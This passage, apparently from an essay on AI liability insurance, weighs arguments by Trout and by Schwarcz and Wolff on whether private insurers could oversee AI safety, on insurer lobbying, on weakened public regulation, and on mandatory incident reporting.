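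Insurers might also lobby for laws that limit what victims can claim. Trout answers that victims' lawyers lobby against such limits, and he cites a study that found little sign that insurers influenced American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. That isn't very reassuring about a monopoly insurer owned by AI developers. Trout himself points out that, where courts judge negligence by common industry practice, a monopoly insurer can reduce the claims it pays by keeping industry standards low, which is one reason he favours strict liability.

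Governments might still leave safety to the insurer and neglect their own rules. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this happened in cybersecurity. A 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data, but Congress didn't require critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks more generally until 2022. In the meantime, officials hoped insurers would gather the information. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI incident reports, audits and tests now.

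Trout agrees that private oversight could displace public regulation, but he thinks the two can also support each other. The threat of government action can keep a private regulator strict, and insurers sometimes develop a safety measure that the government later makes compulsory, as with airbags. He also supports disclosure laws, so the two sides disagree less about reporting than about what insurers could do with the reports. Requiring reporting first would make sense, because incident reports would be useful to regulators even if no insurance market developed, and an insurer without them would probably charge by size.
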